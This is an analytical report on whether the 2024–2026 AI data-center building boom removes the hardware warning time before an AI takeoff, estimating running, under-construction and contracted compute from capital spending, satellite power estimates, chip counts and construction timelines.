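# Early data-center building and the loss of hardware warning time before an AI takeoff

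## How data-center construction could give warning of an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. Its onset is the date that acceleration begins. Governments and other outsiders want early warning of the onset, and data-center construction seems to offer it. If fast progress needs a lot of new computing hardware, that hardware has to go in very large buildings, which usually take a year or more to finish. Anyone who watches the building sites should then get months or years of warning.

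That reasoning assumes that construction comes late. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI companies' construction since 2024 has been larger, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. If the data centers are already running when AI progress takes off, nobody has to build anything unusual, so people watching the sites would see nothing new.

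### Compute, power and lead time

Compute is processing capacity for training and running AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models one AI developer through a takeoff, counts chips, data centers and electricity as compute. The developer uses a single pool of it to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, but its owner can reassign it without changing how the data center looks.

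Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI explains its conversion in *Methodology*, the documentation for its public database of AI data centers. It multiplies the number of chips at a site by each chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, then divides by the H100's rate, about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A site with 100,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as an H100, counts as 250,000 H100-equivalents.

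Electrical power is the other common measure, but it can refer to either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the most that the AI chips, the servers that hold them and the switches that connect them can draw. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and by 1.4 for most other operators. A "one-gigawatt data center" may therefore have a full gigawatt for its computers if the figure is IT power, or only about 700 megawatts if it is total facility power.

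The same group estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets). About $26 billion goes to servers and networking, and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. So roughly two thirds of the money is spent on equipment that isn't visible in satellite images.

Lead time is the time from the decision to build or buy something until it works, and it grows with the size of the project. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates almost no lead time for renting up to a few thousand chips, half a year for buying tens of thousands, one to two years for constructing a data center, and four or five years for a new leading-edge chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. There are exceptions (Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days), but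 in general, the more compute a takeoff needs beyond what already exists, the longer that compute takes to obtain, which is why hardware is useful as a warning.

### When does a takeoff begin?

Writers have defined "takeoff" in different ways. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it slow if it took decades and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning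 engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the developer goes at full speed.

Outsiders would see economic growth of Christiano's kind in public statistics, but AI can speed up AI research inside a laboratory well before the company sells anything new.

Even with the definition settled, the onset is hard to date. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest dating it to the point at which 1% more AI labor speeds up research by a tenth as much as 1% more human labor would. They concede that the cut-off is arbitrary, and nobody outside the company could calculate it. Chan and colleagues leave the exact definition to future work, but they report how fast the underlying quantities can change. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level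 human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months between March and August 2026, less time than most companies need to build a data center.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

How much building a takeoff involves depends on which part of AI development is feeding back on itself. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops:

- **Software.** AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and the resulting better AI improves them further. The main delay is the training of a new model, about three months. Refinements to an existing model take much less.
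- **Chip technology.** AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but a few new chips change little. Taking the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue as a guide, the paper estimates about 12 months to print as many chips as already exist, or less for a developer that concentrates the new chips on its largest training runs.
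- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, and eventually mine the materials for them. New factories take years.

According to the paper, companies will probably automate the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers already have the data on how their own staff do it. Chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, and they have to run experiments in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with other areas of AI.

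Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, rising to 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops. These are judgments based on rather thin historical data about returns to research, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Still, they suggest a roughly even chance that a software-only takeoff is possible, driven by better algorithms and data on roughly the compute that already exists. The alternative is a compute-bound takeoff, which can continue only as fast as someone adds compute.

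Both hardware loops lead to data-center construction, because better chips and more chips both need buildings with power and cooling. Construction is not itself one of the three loops, and a developer short of compute can also order more of today's chips without going through any of them. Those chips need buildings too, so data centers are a natural place to watch for warning of a takeoff.

Data-center construction is also hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that large-scale AI takes thousands of specialized chips in a big, power-hungry facility, which outsiders can detect and measure in ways they can't with an algorithm. Epoch AI searches satellite images for rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs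 went up. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone.

Software progress doesn't leave the traces that data-center construction does. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing, because they use the relevant systems internally before releasing them.

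Outside observers also have an incomplete picture of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database lists a planned site only once construction has started, so it mostly shows capacity expected within the next two or three years. The contracts that determine which AI company uses which building are often secret. Observers can estimate roughly how much compute is coming, but they know much less about who will use it or for what.

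### Advance notice and hardware delay

Warning time is the time when outsiders can see that a takeoff is coming or under way and can still act. Hardware can provide it both before and after the takeoff's onset. Advance notice is the time between the first visible sign of construction and the onset of the takeoff it is supposed to signal. Hardware delay is the time after onset when a lack of compute holds the takeoff up.

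Suppose a hypothetical developer has 2 million H100-equivalents of compute and would need 10 million to complete a takeoff. Each of its data centers takes two years to build, from clearing the land to running the chips. In one scenario, the developer starts building only when it sees, a year before the takeoff begins, that its AI systems will soon do most of its research. In the other, it builds earlier because it expects to sell the capacity to customers.

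| | Builds on demand | Builds early |
|---|---|---|
| Crews clear land | January 2030 | January 2027, and at other sites every year after |
| Onset | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| The needed compute works | January 2032 | January 2029 |
| Advance notice | 12 months | None that an observer could use |
| Hardware delay | 12 months | None |

The arithmetic behind the middle column is worth writing out. Let *s* be the date of the first visible sign, *L* the lead time and *o* the onset. Then

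advance notice = *o* − *s*

hardware delay = *s* + *L* − *o*, or zero if that is negative.

As long as the developer has to wait for the data center, the outsiders' notice and the developer's wait add up to the construction lead time, *L*, which is two years here. Breaking ground earlier lengthens the notice and shortens the wait by the same amount. Lead times therefore matter a great deal to anyone who relies on hardware for warning.

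With early building, or front-loading, the sum no longer gives the warning time. The needed compute is running two years before onset, so the delay is zero. The advance notice has nominally grown to four years, since crews first cleared land in January 2027. But the construction, though as visible as ever, is no longer evidence about the date, because crews cleared more land in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and the site built just before onset looked like all the others. An observer who assumed that onset follows a year after ground-breaking would have predicted a takeoff for 2028, then for 2029, then for 2030, and by 2031 people would probably have stopped listening.

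Even partial front-loading can reduce the warning time. If the missing compute is in half-finished buildings at onset and starts running in July 2031, the delay is six months instead of twelve. The committed pipeline, meaning compute not yet running whose construction or purchase is under way or under contract, therefore counts along with the chips in operation. Installed compute also keeps growing whatever any one developer does, as *Agreements Have a Clock* points out, so the later the onset, the more hardware will already be in place.

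Unlike advance notice, hardware delay helps outsiders only if they find out that the takeoff has started. In the on-demand case, an unusually large construction site might alert them. If nothing does, events still move more slowly for a year, but outsiders don't use that time to respond.

### The claim and what would make it false

The front-loading claim is that the data-center building boom of 2024–2026 puts enough compute in place or under contract that a takeoff would need no unusual construction when it begins. Outsiders would then lose most of the warning that hardware could have given them.

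Early construction removes the hardware warning only if compute is ahead of need. Epoch AI reasonably argued that investors facing uncertain returns would not pay for an enormous expansion at once. They would scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and check the revenue before paying for the next. Construction would then stay close to demand and leave little spare compute for a takeoff. However, full data centers would not prove that a developer lacks the compute for a takeoff, because it could move chips from its customers to its researchers.

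The argument that early building removes this warning also fails if a takeoff needs far more compute than anyone has committed. Running the AI researchers probably wouldn't require that much. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, and if it takes about as much compute to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. It is less clear how much compute the AI researchers' experiments would need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one, research labor and compute are substitutes, so many more AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, they are complements, so extra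 researchers achieve little without extra chips. A year later, Chan and colleagues called the evidence mixed.

There is a limit at the other end as well. If a takeoff could run on the compute that would have existed without any boom, hardware never offered much warning and the boom took little away. Early building does its damage in between, where a takeoff needs more than that smaller stock but no more than companies have now built or ordered. Whether the real requirement falls in that range is a matter of estimation, in these steps:

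1. Count the compute that is running, under construction or under contract.
2. Time each stage of construction, from bare land to working chips.
3. Estimate how much compute a takeoff would need.
4. Compare the requirement with the count, and see what wait remains.
5. Ask whether a hardware overhang, meaning more compute in existence than a new AI capability needs when it first appears, would make the takeoff more abrupt.
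6. Choose the signals that can still give warning.

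## Counting the compute that is running, under construction or under contract

Compute that is running could be used in a takeoff immediately. Compute in a half-finished building could be used in one that begins in a year or two, and compute that exists only in a contract may arrive late or never. The count therefore needs a column for each, and the second and third columns together make up the committed pipeline. The figures also come in three units, with no simple conversion between them.

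| | Running | Under construction | Under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Past capital expenditure on equipment still in use | Money spent on sites that haven't opened | Purchase commitments, and leases that haven't started |
| Power | What open sites can draw | What builders plan to add where work has begun | Gigawatts in leases and supply deals |
| Chips | H100-equivalents installed | H100-equivalents expected at those sites | Chips on order |

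Dollar figures are the easiest of the three measures to find, because listed companies have to report them to investors, but they are the furthest from what a takeoff would use. Outsiders can check power from photographs. Chips are the best measure, but companies seldom publish how many they have at a site.

### Dollars

According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the hyperscalers (the giant cloud companies) had capital expenditure of $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up spending by the four largest in the United States: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion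 and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. Vanguard's total is about 6% above the midpoint of that range, perhaps because it covers more companies or treats leases differently.

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Vanguard reports an analysts' consensus of about $1.1 trillion for that year and roughly the same each year to 2030. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the market researcher TrendForce expects nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60% more in 2027. Such forecasts have tended to be too low (in January the four companies' plans for 2026 added up to only about $640 billion). But the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past year, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 70% to $62 billion,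 so further growth in spending will probably take more borrowing.

Rising prices mean that compute grows more slowly than spending. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise 92%, from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while the number of servers shipped rises by almost 36%. The average AI server would therefore cost about 41% more (1.92 / 1.36 ≈ 1.41). Part of that increase comes from better hardware, since buyers are moving to rack-sized systems with more chips in each, and part comes from scarcity, especially of memory. TrendForce also attributes some of the higher spending to advance payments that suppliers want, which add no compute until the parts arrive.

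Capital expenditure also includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

A count should also separate servers from buildings, because they last for different lengths of time. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Those are accounting lives, and a company can run a server for longer or scrap it sooner. Still, a server bought in 2024 will probably stop counting as running compute around 2030, while the building remains. The owner can then add compute without clearing more land by filling the same building with faster chips, as long as the power and cooling suffice.

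The "under contract" column is larger and vaguer. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of what the company, quoted by Fitzgerald, calls "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". According to the quarterly filing, which Rijo (2026) examines in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, the purchases include chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, and the payments stretch past 2031. Data-center and energy leases that hadn't started came to $130.5 billion, presumably most of the $152 billion. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. It pays those only if the other companies don't, so they add nothing to the count.

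A company can have a lot of compute and almost no capital expenditure. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By November 10, when the company amended its share prospectus, its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, most of them for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of September 30, that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and that nearly all the rest comes between 2031 and 2045. For an analyst worried about a takeoff in 2028, the obligations for the next two or three years matter more than the total.

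Writers have reached different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated $542–567 billion from the October prospectus. An earlier filing already contained $895.4 billion of commitments comparable to the November figure, so the totals probably differ because the writers counted different obligations.

Contracts also make it easy to count the same chips twice. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Those three companies build data centers with their own capital expenditure, so adding their spending to Anthropic's commitments counts many of the same chips twice.

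A single Anthropic project can turn up in even more places. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces about $35 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and another $15.2 billion of loans for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The chip company Broadcom stands behind much of the first debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Google stands behind the building loans in case the operator, Fluidstack, stops paying its rent. The one project therefore shows up as Anthropic's leases, the builders' loans, Broadcom's guarantee and Google's backstop. The safe rule is to count by owner or by user, and never to add the two. (The project is also a useful check on costs. The building loans work out at $10.6 billion per gigawatt, close to the $12 billion that Epoch AI allows for land, buildings and utility works.)

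Some contracts are easy to leave. From May to October 2026 Anthropic made deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, Forlini reports. SpaceX's prospectus describes an agreement at $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If either side cancels, the chips keep running for somebody else, so Anthropic's share of the world's compute falls but the total stays the same.

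### Power

Satellite images give a count that doesn't depend on company accounts. To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space of each unit. Statistical models, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then give the heat that each unit can remove. The IT power follows:

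IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling also carries away heat from lighting and power supplies.

At one building of Google's Omaha data center, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the same building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out to 212 MW by the industry's rule of thumb that 3 gallons per minute remove 4,396 watts.

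The model doesn't always work this well. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model also can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it can avoid the cooling model. It multiplies that number by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but chip numbers are harder to get. Permits also help, though a company's plans can change after it files them. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

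The resulting figures for the largest sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6. All figures are for IT power. A dash means the site is outside the top three by current power or the top five by planned power.

| Site | Running (MW) | Planned in all (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
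| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | – | 1,632 | 2028 |

At New Carlisle, 1,037 MW counts as running and the remaining 888 MW as under construction. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That gives a range of 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle's running capacity, so Abilene could well be the larger of the two.

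The database also leaves out most sites that will never reach 100 MW, most sites that opened before 2024, and every site where construction hasn't started. Sites in the last group may already be under contract, so an analyst has to find them in company filings.

Turning power into dollars takes some care with definitions. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) the price was about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The group's current documentation has $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. That looks like a fall in prices, but it's almost certainly the same price with a different denominator, because IT power is 1.14 times server power and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is $38.6 billion. For Fairwater Wisconsin the conversion runs:

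2,263 MW of IT power ÷ 1.14 ≈ 1,985 MW of server power

1.985 GW × $44 billion ≈ $87 billion

Multiplying 2.263 by $44 billion directly gives $100 billion, which includes the cost of more than a quarter of a gigawatt that doesn't exist.

The same price, $38 billion per gigawatt, gives a rough check on the spending figures. If the four big companies spent all of this year's roughly $730 billion on AI data centers, they would get about 19 GW of IT power. They will get less because part of the money goes elsewhere and part pays for sites that open later.

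### Chips

The compute in a megawatt depends on which chips use it. Epoch AI's site-by-site projections put New Carlisle at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in March 2028 and Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028, on 15% less planned power. Hyperion would have about 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt and New Carlisle about 900, mostly because Hyperion opens later and will presumably get newer chips. An analyst who counted only gigawatts would wrongly rank New Carlisle above Hyperion.

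Chip counts are also uncertain because Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a building contains. It infers the likely types from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. Errors in the chip type therefore add to any errors in the power estimate.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000, which is nearly three doublings in 21 months. If Hyperion, which is already under construction, reaches 3.7 million on schedule, the doubling time after May 2026 will lengthen slightly, to a little over eight months.

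The total matters more to a takeoff than the largest site, because AI researchers' experiments could run at several sites at once. Epoch AI put the world's stock at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, counting chips that manufacturers had delivered to customers. The site projections, which date from about June 2026, add up to between 12 and 13 million H100-equivalents running in early December 2026, excluding a row labeled as a test that repeats Google's Omaha site. If the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, a rough estimate of the world total is 27 million. The stated range for coverage, 30% to 79%, gives a total between 16 and 42 million, though the low end is hard to believe because customers already had about 15 million a year earlier.

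The same projections add about 17 million more chips by spring 2028 at the sites Epoch AI tracks, so the total under construction at those sites is already larger than the total running. Both totals are uncertain. The running total includes a million chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that was due to open only in mid-November, so a short delay there would lower it noticeably. The total under construction may be too low, because several Stargate sites have no projected chips yet and count as zero.

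### OpenAI and Anthropic

A takeoff would probably start inside one company, so the world total needs to be broken down by company. Public figures for individual laboratories are poor. The best known come from an OpenAI memo that Bloomberg obtained in April 2026. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4 GW. OpenAI was planning for 30 GW by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 GW by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure for Anthropic is a competitor's estimate, from a document meant to show that OpenAI was ahead.

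OpenAI's 30 GW is a plan and doesn't belong in any of the three columns until contracts back it. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost over $1.1 trillion to build, while the company was talking of spending $600 billion through 2030, less than half of what it had originally promised. The two figures are compatible, because landlords could pay the initial cost and collect rent for years afterward, but others would have to finance much of the construction.

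Some contracts have followed. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. That would be nearly ten times New Carlisle's present IT power, or about seven times if the figure is total facility power and cooling takes its usual share. In November OpenAI contracted for 457 MW of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Between the two deals, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing revising its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the US elections. Radar Digital is a minor outlet, so its report deserves only a little weight.

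The site data are a more recent source than the memo for the two companies' current compute. Epoch AI names the users of most large sites. By its projections for the start of December 2026, sites used only by Anthropic have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and sites used only by OpenAI have about 1.4 million. Including the sites each company shares with others raises the totals to about 3.2 million for Anthropic and 2.8 million for OpenAI. Both companies may also rent capacity at sites that the database misses or lists without a user. The ranges overlap too much to show which company has more.

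### Which announcements to leave out

In the spring of 2026 many journalists, including Tangermann, reported that companies had delayed or canceled half of the US data-center capacity planned for the year. If that were true, anyone estimating near-term capacity from company announcements would have to halve their estimate.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced the cancellation claim to a Bloomberg article of April 1. The article used data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 and found only about 5 GW of it under construction. Later headlines described the capacity that was not yet under construction as "canceled".

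Knuhtsen and colleagues work with SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers with satellite images and local filings. They think both of Sightline's numbers are wrong. The two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites, not counting what outside developers were building for them. Many of the missing gigawatts were never realistic. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but its website had little besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the ground. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned to open just 50 MW of a 1.2 GW project in 2026, but some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW for that year.

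SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in making free ones look bad. Its main evidence, that its own forecasts have been stable, is also weaker than it seems. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1%, and its forecast for rented buildings changed by less than 5%. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and in June the year was only half over. Its explanation of the disagreement is convincing, however, because the examples are easy to check. It also acknowledges that projects slip. For example, it expects no power at the Stargate site in New Mexico before 2029, a year later than the completion date in the table above.

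Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. By April 2026 the state's grid operator was assessing requests from large customers to connect more than 410 GW, while the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the requests, or about 357 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of that as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 46 GW, an eighth of the data-center requests. Developers can request power at several sites before they have land, money or a customer, and until recently doing so cost them little. New filings slowed after a state law required proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000.

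A project needs more than a press release or a place in a grid queue to belong in the "under contract" column. Knuhtsen and colleagues look for control of the site, equipment on order, a signed grid connection agreement or walls going up. A named tenant and committed financing are also good signs. An analyst who skips these checks will overestimate the pipeline and conclude too early that there is enough hardware for a takeoff.

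There is some later evidence on how much of the serious pipeline was behind schedule. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending guidance by about 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside companies were delivering capacity late. This is only one company, and dollars are an imperfect measure of delay.

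## Timing each stage from bare land to working chips

Compute under construction matters to a takeoff only if it starts working in time. Epoch AI's research overview, *AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering a data center. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI counts from when crews visibly clear the land, and the owner may already have spent two years on permits, power and financing.

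The stages overlap. A developer can order transformers before it has its permits, and chips before the building has a roof. The total wait is therefore the length of the slowest chain of tasks, which at many large sites is now the power supply.

### Land and permits

The giant cloud companies buy land in several places before they need it. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that if a county looks likely to refuse a project, the company often withdraws before the vote, then changes the design or moves to another site. So losing a site delays the company less than it seems to.

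Newer developers find this harder. Cloudburst, the Texas developer with the 1.2 GW plan, announced its site in February 2025. It broke ground on a small first phase that November and got county approval for the larger project in April 2026. By June, 16 months after the announcement, it still hadn't started building the walls.

Outright bans had caused little delay by then. At least 12 states had bills to freeze data-center permits, but the freezes that passed were mostly in places where nobody was building. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, but its governor vetoed the bill, and developers had plans for less than 5 MW there. Local opposition to a funded project usually adds months of hearings rather than stopping it.

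Satellite images show nothing at this stage, but the paperwork is often public. SemiAnalysis uses software to monitor thousands of local government and utility websites, some of which publish scanned or handwritten documents. An analyst without similar software will probably miss much of this paperwork.

### Power

Connecting a data center to the grid now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In October 2026 Microsoft dropped plans to rent a British data center from the cloud company Nscale. Jones (2026) reports in *Microsoft Drops Nscale AI Data Center After UK Power Delays* that grid delays had pushed reliable power there into the 2030s.

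These queues are unlikely to shorten soon. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 GW, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). That is roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main markets, planned data centers would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

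Many builders avoid the queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will burn gas on site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which expects this to save time and raise costs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that chips make up 60–70% of a data center's capital cost and power generation only about 7%. A developer could therefore pay twice as much for generation and still come out ahead if that kept its chips from sitting idle. Data centers could also avoid the queue by agreeing to use less power when demand peaks. The same essay cites a Duke University study which found that if they did this for about 22 hours a year, existing US transmission lines could supply another 76 GW.

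But on-site power has its own queue. Most of the critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main production lines three to four years ahead. Suppliers quote three to five years for a bushing, a small part for the device that adjusts a transformer's voltage, and this delays the whole transformer. Large buyers therefore order equipment while they are still planning a site, and pay deposits of 10–15% to hold a place in the queue for on-site generation. If a buyer drops out, the next one takes the slot.

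Dwarkesh Podcast argues that money could shorten these waits. The three largest makers of gas turbines expected to earn $100 billion over five years from about 100 GW of turbines, while investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If data-center companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Turbine makers have been cautious because they expanded in the early 2000s and demand then collapsed. The argument is sound but limited, because new factories take two or three years to build and the order books were still full in June 2026. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia in September 2025 that won't open until 2028.

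The Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, ran into almost all of these problems. Its developers planned two gas plants on site. New Mexico requires a stricter air permit for a plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons, and judged the proposed limits unenforceable. They also received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing.

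In April 2026 Oracle, which will own the hardware there, withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and all of it was to come through a single unbuilt pipeline. The pipeline company had promised gas by August 15. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. The company then said under oath that no other route would work. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects no power there before 2029 because of the gas problems.

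Satellite images from February showed foundation work under way, which looks like normal progress. Only the permit and pipeline filings showed that the site was in trouble.

### Buildings and cooling

Building the shell is the easiest stage to watch and often the quickest to finish. xAI set up its first Colossus site in 122 days, but it used an existing warehouse. That record is for fitting out a building, so it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build on bare land.

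The cloud company Nebius tried for a similar pace with a new building in New Jersey. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using precast walls and equipment assembled in factories. The walls went up very fast, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer than building the shell. By October only 25 MW was ready. A satellite image from December 15 showed workers still installing the chillers for the other 25 MW, and SemiAnalysis estimates that they finished in January or February 2026. By that estimate, the full 50 MW took ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

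Chillers sit on the roof or beside the building, so missing ones are easy to spot. Core Scientific had promised to deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025, some of it at its campus in Denton, Texas. An image from October 29 showed several Denton buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay. Epoch AI estimates that about 40,000 H100-equivalents were running at Denton at the end of December, and projected 250,000 for the end of June 2026.

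Similar gaps may explain the late deliveries that led Microsoft to lower its spending guidance in October 2026. Its capital expenditure for the quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that the finance chief, Amy Hood, was raising such delays on an earnings call for the third time.

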